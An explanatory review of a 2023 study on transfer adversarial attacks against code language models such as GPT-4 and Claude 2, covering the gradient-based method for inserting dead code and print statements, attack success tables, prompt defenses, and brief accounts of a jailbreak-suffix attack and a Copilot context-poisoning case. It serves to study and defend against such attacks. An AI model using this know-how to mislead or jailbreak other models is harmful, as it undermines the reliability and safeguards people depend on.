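# Transfer attacks and prompt defenses for code language models: the 2023 study by Zhang, Fredrikson and colleagues

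## What did the study test, and how were its misleading programs made?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The classic examples are photographs with a few altered pixels, but programs can be altered for the same purpose. In *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether adversarial examples made for a small, specialized model of code would also mislead large language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The altered programs did mislead them, causing wrong answers in 21% to 53% of the cases that each model had previously got right. For GPT-4, a well-chosen prompt cut the rate to about 4%.

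Five of the six authors, Chi Zhang, Ravi Mangal, Matt Fredrikson, Limin Jia and Corina Păsăreanu, were at Carnegie Mellon University. The sixth, Zifan Wang, was at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 22 November 2023. A five-page version, *Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, appeared in October 2024 at ASE, a conference on automated software engineering, and added Ruoshi Zhao, an independent researcher, as an author. In this version, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the main results and added a second attack, in which a language model writes the misleading text. They called their experiments preliminary and conceded that the results "may not be surprising", since researchers already knew that adversarial changes can carry over from one model to another.

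Wang and Fredrikson had also worked on a better-known attack, described in a July 2023 paper. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* credits it to Andy Zou, Zico Kolter, Wang and Fredrikson; a later revision of the paper lists two more people. The attack targeted "aligned" chatbots, which their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for a string of text that would make such a chatbot comply when a user added it to the end of a harmful request. They ran the search on open models, mainly two versions of Vicuna, and then tried the strings on commercial chatbots. The success rate reached 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% against Claude.

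The coding study follows the same plan, but its attacker wants a wrong answer about a program rather than forbidden content. The search also takes far less computation, because it runs on a seq2seq model with 48 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), while the smaller Vicuna has 7 billion. In the seq2seq model, an encoder compresses the program into a list of numbers, and a decoder produces the answer from that list. Zou and colleagues suspected that their strings worked well on OpenAI's models partly because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's output. That explanation cannot apply to the seq2seq model, which learned from a collection of Python programs older than any of these chatbots.

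A change to a program is semantics-preserving if the program computes the same thing afterwards. Examples include renaming a variable and adding dead code, which is code that can never run. An attacker who alters an image only has to keep it looking the same, but an altered program must also keep working, as Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*. Research on code therefore restricts the attacker to a small set of permitted edits.

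An attacker can find the most damaging edits to a program more easily with access to the model's parameters and its gradients, which measure how much the model's error would change with each small change in the input. An attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2020) ran one on three kinds of code model. They held the parameters fixed, used the gradients to edit the program, and changed a model's answer up to 94% of the time. Outsiders cannot run this attack directly on GPT-4 or Claude 2 because those models' parameters are not public. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the edits on a model whose parameters are available and then tries the edited programs on the closed one.

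Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks and defenses on code summarization, which here means predicting a function's name from its body. The task suits an experiment because the name the programmer gave each function serves as the right answer, and it usually reflects what the function is for.

A wrong function name does little harm in itself, but misleading a model could matter more in other tasks that involve reading code. Srikant and colleagues give two examples. An attacker might edit a malicious program until a classifier labels it benign, or disguise open-source code so that a company can use it undetected in a proprietary product. The second example is similar to deceiving an authorship attribution model, which guesses who wrote a piece of code. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) lists swapping one kind of loop for another and adding print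 statements among the rewrites that best deceive such models.

Attackers may also want to manipulate coding assistants. *XOXO* (2025) describes a case in which an attacker alters code that GitHub Copilot gathers as context, without changing what the code does. When a developer then makes an ordinary request, Copilot responds with code open to SQL injection, a flaw that lets outsiders run their own commands on a database. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) covers code search engines, where the attacker wants a doctored snippet to appear in a developer's search results. These attacks differ from the one in the 2023 study, and their success is not evidence for its results, but they show why someone might want to mislead a code model.

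### How the attack picks its edits

Zhang and colleagues did not invent the attack. They took it from Srikant and colleagues, who had designed it for small models, including seq2seq. It permits six kinds of edit. Four replace something already in the program:

- the name of a local variable
- the name of a function's parameter
- the name of an object's field
- a literal "true" or "false", which becomes an equivalent comparison, such as a word set equal to itself

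The other two insert something new, either a print statement or a piece of dead code behind a condition that never holds.

A site is a place where one of these edits could go. In an illustration by Srikant and colleagues, a function called foo has two lines, `b = 0` and `r = b + 5`. It has two sites for renaming (the variables b and r) and three for inserting a print statement (before, between and after the lines). Renaming b to "world" and printing the word "set" at the end changes the predicted name from "foo" to "delete", although the function's arithmetic stays the same.

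The attacker must choose which sites to use, up to a limit of k, and which words to put there. There are too many combinations to try them all. A function with 20 sites offers 15,504 ways to pick five of them, and each of those five can take any word in the model's vocabulary.

Srikant and colleagues write both choices into one formula. The program P is a sequence of n tokens, the words and symbols that the model reads. The vector z has one entry for each position, 1 if the attacker edits there and 0 if not. The vector u holds a candidate token for each position. The edited program P′ is then

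P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u, with at most k sites chosen.

The second term vanishes where z is 0, leaving the original token, and the first term vanishes where z is 1, so the token from u replaces it. Insertions work the same way because the inserted statement has a blank that a token from u fills. The notation is slightly imprecise about the limit, because renaming a variable means editing every place where it occurs. One renamed variable can therefore put several 1s into z, yet Srikant and colleagues count it as one site.

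The attack now looks for the z and u that minimize an "attack loss", for which Srikant and colleagues use cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability, so minimizing it would help the model. The attack must instead minimize a quantity that gets smaller as the correct name becomes less likely, such as the negative of that loss. Srikant and colleagues plainly intend this, since they write that their objective picks replacements that degrade the model's performance. The attack does not aim for any particular wrong name.

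Gradient-based search requires quantities that vary smoothly, but z and u consist of yes-or-no choices, so the search handles them in several steps.

1. **Relax the choices.** Entries of z and u may take any value between 0 and 1. A site can be 0.3 chosen, and its new token can be a blend of several words. The entries of z may still add up to no more than k, and the weights of the words at each position must add up to 1.
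2. **Step and correct.** The algorithm computes the gradient of the attack loss and moves z and u a short way in the direction that lowers it. The move may break the limits, so the algorithm then shifts the values to the nearest ones that respect them. This is projected gradient descent, a standard way to attack image classifiers.
3. **Alternate.** The algorithm can update z and u together, but Srikant and colleagues found that this tends to get stuck at poor solutions. Their preferred version improves the choice of sites while the tokens stay fixed, then improves the tokens while the sites stay fixed, and repeats. Each round costs twice as much, but three rounds did better than ten of the joint version.
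4. **Return to real tokens.** A program cannot contain 0.3 of a print statement. At the end the algorithm treats the fractions as probabilities and draws definite sites and words from them.

Srikant and colleagues also improve the search by smoothing the attack loss. A tiny change in u can make the loss jump, so the gradient at a single point can be a poor guide to the loss nearby. They therefore replace the loss at each point with its average over small random shifts around that point. In practice they average over ten shifts and shift only u, because smoothing the choice of tokens helped most.

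In another of their examples, the model's answer depended on which new name a parameter was given. A short Python function named `__call__` takes a parameter `a`. Renaming `a` to "copies" left the model's answer, "call", unchanged. With smoothing on, the search found "datetime" instead, and the answer changed to "create".

### How well it worked on the small model

Srikant and colleagues tried the attack on 2,800 Python functions that seq2seq had named correctly. They compared it with an earlier method that optimizes the words but picks the sites at random. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, when the attacker may edit one site or five.

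| How the edits were chosen | 1 site | 5 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and words both random | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Earlier method: random sites, optimized words | 19.87 | 37.50 |
| Sites and words optimized together | 23.32 | 41.95 |
| Sites and words optimized in turn | 23.16 | 43.53 |
| Optimized together, with smoothing | 23.95 | 48.70 |
| Optimized in turn, with smoothing | 30.25 | 51.68 |

The first row is the most informative about the kind of weakness involved. Random edits from the same set had no effect, which suggests that clutter alone does not confuse seq2seq and that the damage comes from the search. An effect of exactly zero across 2,800 functions is surprising, though, and the test would be worth repeating. At five sites, choosing the sites well adds about 6 points to the earlier method, and smoothing adds another 8. Adding more sites brings only gradual gains, with the best variant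 reaching about 60% at 20 sites.

The attack does not depend on any single kind of edit. Print statements are the most questionable edit, since adding one changes what the program outputs. Without them, the best variant still reached 51.24% at five sites. Srikant and colleagues also trained a version of the model on code in which placeholders replaced every variable and parameter name, in case seq2seq relied too heavily on those names. The best variant still scored 48.54%.

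These percentages are based on the individual tokens in a function's name. If the right name is "set item" and the model answers "set value", one of the two tokens is wrong. Zhang and colleagues count each whole function as either right or wrong, so the 51.68% here can't be compared directly with the rates in the 2023 study, even though both are called attack success rates.

### An example from the study

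For their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 functions at random from the 2,800, let the attack edit at most five sites in each, and turned smoothing on. They show one function before and after the attack, the `__init__` function of a Python class that sends notifications over a network. This function sets up a new object by storing the details it is given, such as an application name, an icon, a password and a port number. Seq2seq receives such code without indentation or quotation marks.

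The version that Zhang and colleagues show after the attack has five additions, which use up the whole allowance.

| Where the addition goes | What the attack adds |
|---|---|
| Inside the test for default notifications | `if false : traverse = 1` |
| After the line that stores the icon | `print ( pspace )` |
| After the line that stores the host name | `if false : validity = 1` |
| After the line that stores the port | `if false : sl = 1` |
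| At the very end | `if false : evoked = 1` |

Four of the five insertions are dead code because their condition is always false, so the assignments never run. The fifth prints the word "pspace". The attack inserts it as a string, but the stripped form omits the quotation marks, as it does around "localhost" elsewhere in the same function. Without them, Python would read "pspace" as a variable name and stop with an error if no such variable existed. The attack renamed nothing here and left every original line intact. The search chose only five positions and five words, and the words are unrelated to notifications.

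A programmer who looked over this function would notice the additions at once, because four assignments that can never run stand out in a constructor with only eight real ones. The edits are small in the sense that the program still does its job, so it would pass an automatic check of its behavior. The attack is therefore a threat mainly where a model reads code that no person will read closely.

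## Do perturbations made on a small model mislead large language models?

Zhang and colleagues call their 1,000 clean test functions S. S is not a typical sample of Python code, because seq2seq, a small model, had named all of these functions correctly, and it names only about 25% of the full dataset correctly.

Zhang, Fredrikson and colleagues gave five large models the clean functions and the perturbed versions, each edited at no more than five sites. Four were commercial models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude-Instant-1 and Claude-2). The fifth was CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, Meta's open model with 7 billion parameters and extra training on code.

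### Getting one word out of a chat model

Seq2seq produces only a function name, but a chat model can answer at any length and in any words, so Zhang and colleagues asked each model to choose one name from a list. The dataset contains about 14,000 different names, too many for GPT-3.5, which could process only 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) at once. They therefore cut the list to 500 names for each function, the right one and others drawn at random.

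The models still sometimes wrote full sentences or explained the code line by line. Moving the instruction and the list into the system message helped. The system message sets a chat model's general behavior, and models tend to follow it more strictly than a user's message. It included the instruction to "act as a code summarization model that only outputs one word". Several worked examples followed, written as earlier exchanges in which a user supplies a function and the model replies with the function's name, and the test function came last. All the examples used clean code, so the prompt contained no warning about perturbations.

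Zhang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each next token, to 0. At that setting, a model should nearly always choose the most likely token, but some randomness remained. In a side experiment at very low temperature, they repeated the same query several times, asking a model to predict a function's name and state its confidence. The stated confidence varied for one function even though the name stayed the same, while another function got considerably different names with fairly high confidence throughout. They dropped the confidence scores as unreliable. The variation in names also matters for the main experiment, because if a function's predicted name changes between identical runs, an attack on it can appear to succeed by chance.

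### How many answers changed

For each model M, S_M is the part of S that M names correctly when the code is clean. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those functions that M gets wrong after the perturbation:

ASR = (functions in S_M that M names wrongly once perturbed) ÷ (all functions in S_M)

The count includes only functions in S_M, so functions that the model could not name before they were perturbed are not counted as successful attacks. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the percentages that Zhang and colleagues report.

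| Model | Accuracy on clean S (%) | ASR (%) | Correct when clean | Of these, wrong when perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | 100 | 44.76 | 1,000 | unclear |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7 | 29.49 | 607 | 179 |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 21.04 | 670 | 141 |
| Claude-Instant-1 | 47.4 | 25.11 | 474 | 119 |
| Claude-2 | 59.6 | 22.99 | 596 | 137 |
| CodeLlama | 9 | 53.33 | 90 | 48 |

The seq2seq row has no count because 44.76% of 1,000 functions would be 447.6, which is not a whole number. The percentage may come from counting the separate tokens in each name, as Srikant and colleagues did. Every percentage for the large models matches a whole number of functions.

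The CodeLlama result is the least reliable. Zhang and colleagues say it should be taken with "a grain of salt", because the model tended to write long explanations instead of one word. They counted its answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it, so a perturbation could turn a right answer into a wrong one just by changing the wording of the explanation. Even under this rule, CodeLlama named only 90 clean functions correctly. The other models' rates range from 21% to 29%.

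GPT-4 has the lowest rate, but its two-point lead over Claude-2 could easily be chance. A rough 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n functions is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 18.0% to 24.1% for GPT-4 and 19.6% to 26.4% for Claude-2. GPT-3.5, at 25.9% to 33.1%, appears more vulnerable than GPT-4.

Each model also has its own S_M, which weakens these comparisons. GPT-4 correctly named 670 clean functions and Claude-Instant-1 only 474, so GPT-4's rate includes at least 196 functions that Claude-Instant-1 could not name even without an attack. Those functions are probably harder, so GPT-4 may be more robust than the comparison suggests. A fairer test would use only the functions that both models name correctly, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

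### Did the attack transfer, or would any clutter do?

When code was perturbed without any access to the large models, each of them got at least a fifth of its previously correct answers wrong.

Zhang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that adversarial examples transfer from seq2seq to large language models. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) repeats this conclusion, citing the study as a discovery that even small models like seq2seq are enough to generate transferable attacks on large ones. Transfer here means that edits that exploit a weakness in seq2seq also exploit one in GPT-4. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 does worse on any function with five pieces of irrelevant code in it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

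The ASR includes every perturbed function in S_M, whether or not the perturbation fooled seq2seq. By the reported figure, more than half of the attacks on seq2seq failed. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of GPT-4's 141 errors fall on functions that had fooled seq2seq. If fooling seq2seq made no difference to GPT-4, about 45% of the errors, or 63, should fall on those functions. A much higher number would be evidence for transfer, though not proof, since some functions may be easy to disturb in any model. An attack that failed on seq2seq could still work on GPT-4, because the search chose its edits to push seq2seq toward an error, even if they did not push it far enough.

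The more serious gap is that the study has no control with random perturbations. Zhang and colleagues could have inserted the same kinds of statement with randomly chosen words and measured the large models' error rate on the result. Only errors in excess of that rate could be attributed to the optimization. The control is still needed even though random edits had no effect on seq2seq in tests by Srikant and colleagues, because that result comes from a different model and conflicts with earlier work.

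Srikant and colleagues took their six kinds of edit from an earlier paper, *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020). In it, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues applied one edit at a time to attack a seq2seq model trained on Java, filling in the words either at random or by using the gradient. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of predicted tokens that are correct with the share of correct tokens that the model predicts. The model scored 37.8 when not attacked, and the table shows how many points it lost under attack.

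| Edit | Random words | Optimized words |
|---|---|---|
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| Insert a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Rename an object's field | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that optimization made every edit more harmful, but dead code and print statements did roughly half as much damage with random words as with optimized ones. These are the only two kinds of edit in the `__init__` example that Zhang and colleagues print. Large models might react differently, but the Ramakrishnan results are a good reason not to assume that random insertions are harmless.

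Large models can also lose accuracy when nobody has optimized the edits against any model. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that obscuring the names in a program consistently made large language models worse at predicting what the program would do when run, although the size of the loss varied. This evidence is less direct because obscuring names removes helpful information, while inserting dead code does not. Peng, Zhang and colleagues later studied random changes in *Random Perturbation Attacks on LLMs for Code Generation* (2025), but they tested models on writing code, so their work does not provide the missing control.

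Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) used a design that would suit this question in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*. They tested the same programs with several sets of names, including neutral placeholders such as "var0" and names taken from an unrelated piece of code. They point out that a drop in performance does not by itself show how names affect a model, so they also checked whether the wrong answers moved toward the meaning of the misleading names, and found that they often did.

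A similar test of the 2023 attack could compare results on clean code, code with random insertions and code with optimized insertions. Also, if GPT-4 often gave the same wrong name as seq2seq for the same perturbed function, clutter alone would be unlikely to explain the errors.

### Errors that need no attack

The model would probably misname some of the functions in S_M after any change to the input. A function enters S_M because the model named it correctly once. If the model was close to choosing another name, a small change in the input may change its answer. The ASR also counts only right answers that become wrong. It excludes any of GPT-4's 330 wrong answers on clean code that might become right after a perturbation. Even a change with no overall effect on accuracy would therefore produce an ASR above zero.

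Zhang and colleagues did not measure this background rate, but their tests of defensive prompts hint at its size. They ran two handwritten prompts on the clean functions in S_M to check that the defenses did no harm. With only the prompt changed, the models other than CodeLlama now got between 6% and 20% of these functions wrong, depending on the model and the prompt.

With either prompt, GPT-4 misnamed about 8% of the clean functions, or some 55, compared with 141 under attack. GPT-3.5 misnamed at most 45, compared with 179. The perturbations thus seem to have affected these two models more than a change of prompt does. The difference is less clear for the Claude models. With one of the prompts, Claude-2 misnamed 105 clean functions, compared with 137 under attack, and Claude-Instant-1 misnamed 96, compared with 119.

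A new prompt is only a rough substitute for a random change to the code. The prompt itself may cause errors, for instance by telling the model to remove print statements that belong in the function, so these figures can't simply be subtracted from the attack success rates. They do show that many of the correct answers in S_M were fragile even when the code was unchanged.

### Are the measured rates a lower bound?

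Zhang and colleagues call their attack success rates a lower bound, arguing that the real problem is likely to be worse. Choosing from 500 names is easier than choosing from 14,000, and they hold that anything that helps a model answer correctly also makes it less susceptible to attack.

The argument is sound for a single function. If GPT-4 would pick the right name for a perturbed function from 14,000 names, it should also pick it from 500 of them. But the shorter list also changes which functions enter S_M. Suppose GPT-4 ranks a wrong name slightly above the right one for some clean function. A random list of 500 will omit that wrong name about 96% of the time, and GPT-4 may then get the function right. Such borderline functions join S_M only because the task is easier, and GPT-4 may be more likely to get them wrong when they are perturbed.

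An invented example shows how this could reverse the bound. Suppose GPT-4 could name 400 of the clean functions from the full list, and the attack would flip 72 of them, an ASR of 18%. With the short list, the attack flips only 60 of the same 400, as Zhang and colleagues would expect. But the short list also adds 270 borderline functions, and the attack flips 81 of those. The total is 141 out of 670, or 21%, which is the rate they measured for GPT-4 and is higher than the 18% on the harder task.

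The study did not run the longer list on any model, so it is unknown whether the real numbers look like this. The Claude models, which accepted up to 100,000 tokens, could have provided a check. The reasoning works better for plain accuracy on perturbed code, which should only fall as the list of names gets longer.

### Code without line breaks

Python uses line breaks and indentation to show which statements belong to a branch, but the code given to seq2seq has neither. Zhang and colleagues print their example in that form and describe it as a sample of the code in the large models' prompts. Judging by the printed listings, the large models also seem to have received code without line breaks.

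If so, dead code becomes ambiguous. Part of the perturbed `__init__` function reads:

`if false : validity = 1 self . port = int ( port )`

In the actual program, only the assignment to "validity" belongs to the branch that never runs. Nothing in the text shows this, and a reader could just as well take the assignment to the port as part of the dead branch, in which case the new object would never store its port number. Another insertion puts an "if false" between an existing "if" and its "else", so the "else" could belong to either condition. On one reading, the function ignores the list of default notifications that the caller supplied.

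The perturbation preserves the program's meaning, but the text in the prompt may not be enough for a reader to be certain of that meaning. Some of the wrong names could then be reasonable answers to an unclear question. Clean functions are also unclear wherever they contain a branch, but each piece of dead code adds another unclear place.

There is some evidence that the models coped with this ambiguity. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to restore this function to its original form, both worked out the correct indentation without being told to. But this is one fairly conventional function, and its name would be the same on any of these readings. The study gives only total error rates. Separate rates for each kind of edit would help show how much the ambiguity matters, because renamed variables and inserted print statements do not create it. Repeating the test with normally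 formatted code would be better still, since an attacker's code would usually reach a coding assistant in that form.

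## Can a prompt undo the perturbations?

The usual defense against adversarial examples is to retrain the model on them. Zhang and colleagues ruled this out for large language models because it would cost too much and require access to the closed models' parameters. They instead changed only the prompt, which any user can do.

Zhang, Fredrikson and colleagues assume that the defender knows what kinds of perturbation the attacker can make and has some perturbed functions with their correct names. They call these assumptions standard in research on adversarial examples. The assumptions favor the defender, since the perturbed samples come from the same attack that the prompt has to stop.

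### The defensive prompts

The undefended prompt already included clean functions with their names. In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues describe the few-shot defense (FSD) as adding an equal number of randomly chosen perturbed functions, each with its correct name. They hoped the model would learn from these examples to ignore the perturbations. An FSD prompt therefore seems to contain twice as many examples as the undefended one. Without a test that adds the same number of clean examples instead, we can't rule out that some of the benefit comes from the extra examples alone.

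The inverse-transformation defense (InvD) instructs the model to undo the perturbations before choosing a name. The handwritten version, "Remove the if false statement and the print statement", covers both kinds of insertion but none of the four kinds of replacement, such as renamed variables. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking for standardized variable names, but that prompt worked less well.

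Zhang and colleagues first ran InvD in two steps. They prompted the model to write out a cleaned version of the code, then prompted it again to name the result. This resembles chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The model sometimes failed to restore the code, and sometimes restored it but still chose a wrong name. The researchers do not report how often either happened.

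They do show what two models did with the perturbed `__init__` function. GPT-4 removed all five insertions. GPT-3.5 removed four, but from the fifth it deleted only the words "if false" and kept `traverse = 1`. This follows the instruction literally, but it turns an assignment that could never run into one that can.

To save queries, Zhang and colleagues then merged the two steps, so that the model gets the same instruction but outputs only a function name. All the published success rates for InvD come from this one-step form. Because the models never write out any cleaned code, it is unclear whether they removed anything. The instruction may only have warned them that print statements and "if false" branches don't matter.

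In meta-prompting, GPT-4 generated the instruction. For example-based meta-prompting (EBMP), Zhang and colleagues gave it a couple of functions in their original and perturbed forms, without explaining the changes. For perturbation-aware meta-prompting (PAMP), they also described the kinds of perturbation. Each method produced one prompt, which replaced the handwritten instruction in one-step InvD.

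The EBMP prompt is an instruction to remove "any extraneous and unnecessary lines or elements", without naming any particular kind of edit. The PAMP prompt lists print statements, dead code, replaced literals and renamed variables, parameters and fields. Both also require correct syntax and unchanged logic. Zhang and colleagues concede that their own prompt should have included that requirement.

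The generated prompts differ from the handwritten one by more than such additions, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as otherwise almost identical. EBMP covers any kind of clutter, and PAMP covers renaming. PAMP also calls for the "original names", which the model can only guess from the rest of the code. Zhang and colleagues tested each prompt only as a whole, so their results do not show which wording mattered.

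### How far the attack success rate fell

The table gives each model's results on its own S_M, the set of functions it named correctly without a defense. Clean errors are the unperturbed functions in S_M that the model gets wrong with the defensive prompt. Zhang and colleagues had the resources to test the generated prompts only on the two GPT models.

| Model | Defense | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean errors (%) | ASR (%) | ASR with no defense (%) |
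|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | FSD | 93.57 | 6.43 | 30.15 | 29.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | InvD, handwritten | 92.59 | 7.41 | 24.71 | 29.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | InvD with EBMP | 89.71 | 10.29 | 10.48 | 29.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | InvD with PAMP | 94.3 | 5.7 | 6.07 | 29.49 |
| GPT-4 | FSD | 91.94 | 8.06 | 14.63 | 21.04 |
| GPT-4 | InvD, handwritten | 91.79 | 8.21 | 16.57 | 21.04 |
| GPT-4 | InvD with EBMP | 95.4 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 21.04 |
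| GPT-4 | InvD with PAMP | 94.96 | 5.04 | 3.86 | 21.04 |
| Claude-Instant-1 | FSD | 90.51 | 9.49 | 9.70 | 25.11 |
| Claude-Instant-1 | InvD, handwritten | 79.75 | 20.25 | 19.20 | 25.11 |
| Claude-2 | FSD | 86.58 | 13.42 | 10.91 | 22.99 |
| Claude-2 | InvD, handwritten | 82.38 | 17.62 | 20.97 | 22.99 |
| CodeLlama | FSD | 74.44 | 25.56 | 66.67 | 53.33 |
| CodeLlama | InvD, handwritten | 50 | 50 | 74.44 | 53.33 |

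FSD cut the attack success rate by more than half on both Claude models and by about 6 percentage points on GPT-4, but it did not help GPT-3.5. Handwritten InvD lowered the rate by 2 to 6 points on every model except CodeLlama. The generated prompts worked much better, lowering the rate on GPT-4 to about 4%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute PAMP's lead over EBMP to the information it contains about the attack. On GPT-4 the lead is only about three functions and could easily be chance, but it is clearer on GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues show how GPT-3.5 restored the `__init__` function with each prompt. With EBMP, it deleted the "if false" conditions but kept all five inserted statements. It removed all five with PAMP, but also lost the parameters' default values. Yet even EBMP cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 by almost two thirds, which suggests that a prompt can help a model that would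 not clean the code properly if asked to write it out.

The results for the generated prompts also seem to come from slightly different sets of functions. GPT-3.5's four percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of functions out of the 607 in its S_M, but they all do out of 544. GPT-4's fit a total of 674 rather than 670. Zhang and colleagues may have rerun the clean functions and drawn up new sets, though they don't mention it. The difference hardly matters for GPT-4, but GPT-3.5's smaller set may leave out some of the most fragile functions and so make the defense look better. That could not account for the whole improvement. Even if all 63 missing functions were among the 150 that GPT-3.5 got wrong with handwritten InvD, it would still have got 16% of the other 544 wrong with that prompt, well above 10.48% and 6.07%.

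The 2023 text contradicts the table in two places. Zhang and colleagues write that with the EBMP prompt the attack "fails to have any effect", because every function that a model named correctly in its clean form was also named correctly when perturbed. The table gives error rates of 10.48% and 4.3%. They may have meant only the functions that a model still named correctly with the defense in place. That could be true for GPT-4, but not for GPT-3.5, which made more errors on perturbed code than on clean code. They also write that FSD lowered CodeLlama's attack success rate, but the table shows a rise from 53.33% to 66.67%. In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues keep the figures, drop the claim about EBMP and say that the defenses are not effective on CodeLlama.

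### What the prompts cost on clean code

With PAMP, GPT-4 got 5.04% of clean functions wrong and 3.86% of perturbed ones, so the attack no longer has a visible effect. FSD's error rates on clean and perturbed code are also close on the Claude models. It seems to neutralize the attack there about as well as PAMP does on GPT-4, but it causes more errors on clean code. In both cases, the remaining errors probably come from the prompt or from chance. However, similar totals do not prove that the attack changed nothing, because the errors on clean and perturbed code may fall on different functions.

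The handwritten InvD prompt did more harm than good with Claude-2. It prevented a net 12 errors on perturbed code but turned 105 correct answers on clean code into wrong ones.

Whether a defense is worth using depends on how often attacks happen. Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker has perturbed, c the clean error rate with the defense, and a₀ and a₁ the attack success rates without and with it. On S_M the undefended model makes no clean errors, so its overall error rate is a₀q. With the defense, the rate is c(1 − q) + a₁q. The two are equal when

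q = c ÷ (c + a₀ − a₁)

For GPT-4 with PAMP, the break-even point is 5.04 ÷ (5.04 + 21.04 − 3.86), or about 23%, so the prompt reduces total errors only if attackers have perturbed more than that share of the inputs. The figure is 38% for Claude-Instant-1 with FSD, 56% for GPT-4 with FSD and 90% for Claude-2 with InvD. Few coding assistants are likely to face attacks that often. However, the calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and someone screening code for malware might accept many extra errors on unperturbed code to stop one attack.

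It also overstates how much the defense reduces accuracy on clean code. GPT-4 had named every clean function in S_M correctly, so PAMP could only lose correct answers there, and it lost about 34. But it might also have corrected some of the roughly 330 functions outside S_M, which GPT-4 had misnamed. If it corrected about one in ten of those, its net effect on clean accuracy would be zero, and the prompt would be worth using even if attacks were rare. Zhang and colleagues could have checked this by running the defense on all 1,000 clean functions.

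Some of the lost answers may be due to chance rather than the prompt. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave models the same questions ten times at temperature 0. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer all ten times for 91% of the questions in an accounting test, but only 63% in a test about geometric shapes. Shorter answers varied less, so one-word names are probably among the steadier outputs. Running the undefended prompt on S_M a second time would show how many answers change by chance.

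### Letting the model say "I don't know"

Zhang and colleagues also hoped that a model might recognize when perturbed code had confused it. They first tried having the model state a confidence score, but dropped the scores as unreliable. They had tested the scores only by how consistently the model repeated its answer, and a model can repeat the same wrong name every time. Comparing the stated confidence with the share of correct names would have been a more direct test. Training may work better than a prompt. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that training models to state their confidence before and after reasoning made those statements more accurate, but the tests covered mathematics and question answering, not perturbed code.

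Next, they let the models answer "I don't know". The clean columns below cover all 1,000 functions in S, and the perturbed columns cover only S_M.

| Model | Abstains on clean code (%) | Clean accuracy, with and without the option (%) | Abstains on perturbed code (%) | ASR, with and without the option (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 27.8 | 40.6 / 60.7 | 83.20 | 6.43 / 29.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 64.5 / 67 | 0 | 22.09 / 21.04 |
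| Claude-Instant-1 | 1 | 44.1 / 47.4 | 6.33 | 21.10 / 25.11 |
| Claude-2 | 2.3 | 58.1 / 59.6 | 8.05 | 19.13 / 22.99 |
| CodeLlama | 59.9 | 6.5 / 9 | 91.11 | 1.11 / 53.33 |

When GPT-3.5 could abstain, its attack success rate was 6.43%, almost as low as with PAMP. That rate doesn't count abstentions, though, and GPT-3.5 named only about 10% of the perturbed functions correctly, compared with 71% when it had to choose a name. If the attacker only wants to prevent a correct answer, allowing abstentions makes the attack far more successful.

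Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstentions could help detect attacks on GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama. GPT-3.5 abstains much more often on perturbed code, but if one input in a hundred were perturbed, only about 3% of its abstentions would be due to attacks and the rest would be false alarms.

GPT-4's clean accuracy fell from 67% to 64.5%, a loss of at least 25 correct answers, after the prompt gave it an option to abstain that it never used. Zhang and colleagues write that accuracy fell for every model except GPT-4, which is another mismatch with their own table.

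Combining the option to abstain with the other defenses did not clearly help. With FSD, GPT-3.5 abstained less often, on 59.14% of perturbed functions, but the attack success rate was 14.00%. For Claude-2 with FSD, adding the option raised the attack success rate from 10.91% to 18.12%. Zhang and colleagues call these experiments inconclusive.

Giving a model the option to abstain can itself make it abstain. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as a possible answer to true-or-false questions, and the accuracy of three newer models fell by about 20 points on average. When they removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 likewise abstained on many clean functions that it could name. The comparison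 is loose, because picking one of 500 names is more like answering a multiple-choice question, and the extra option had little effect on those. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on questions that included unanswerable ones. They found that larger models were little better at knowing when to abstain, and concluded that the problem was still unsolved.

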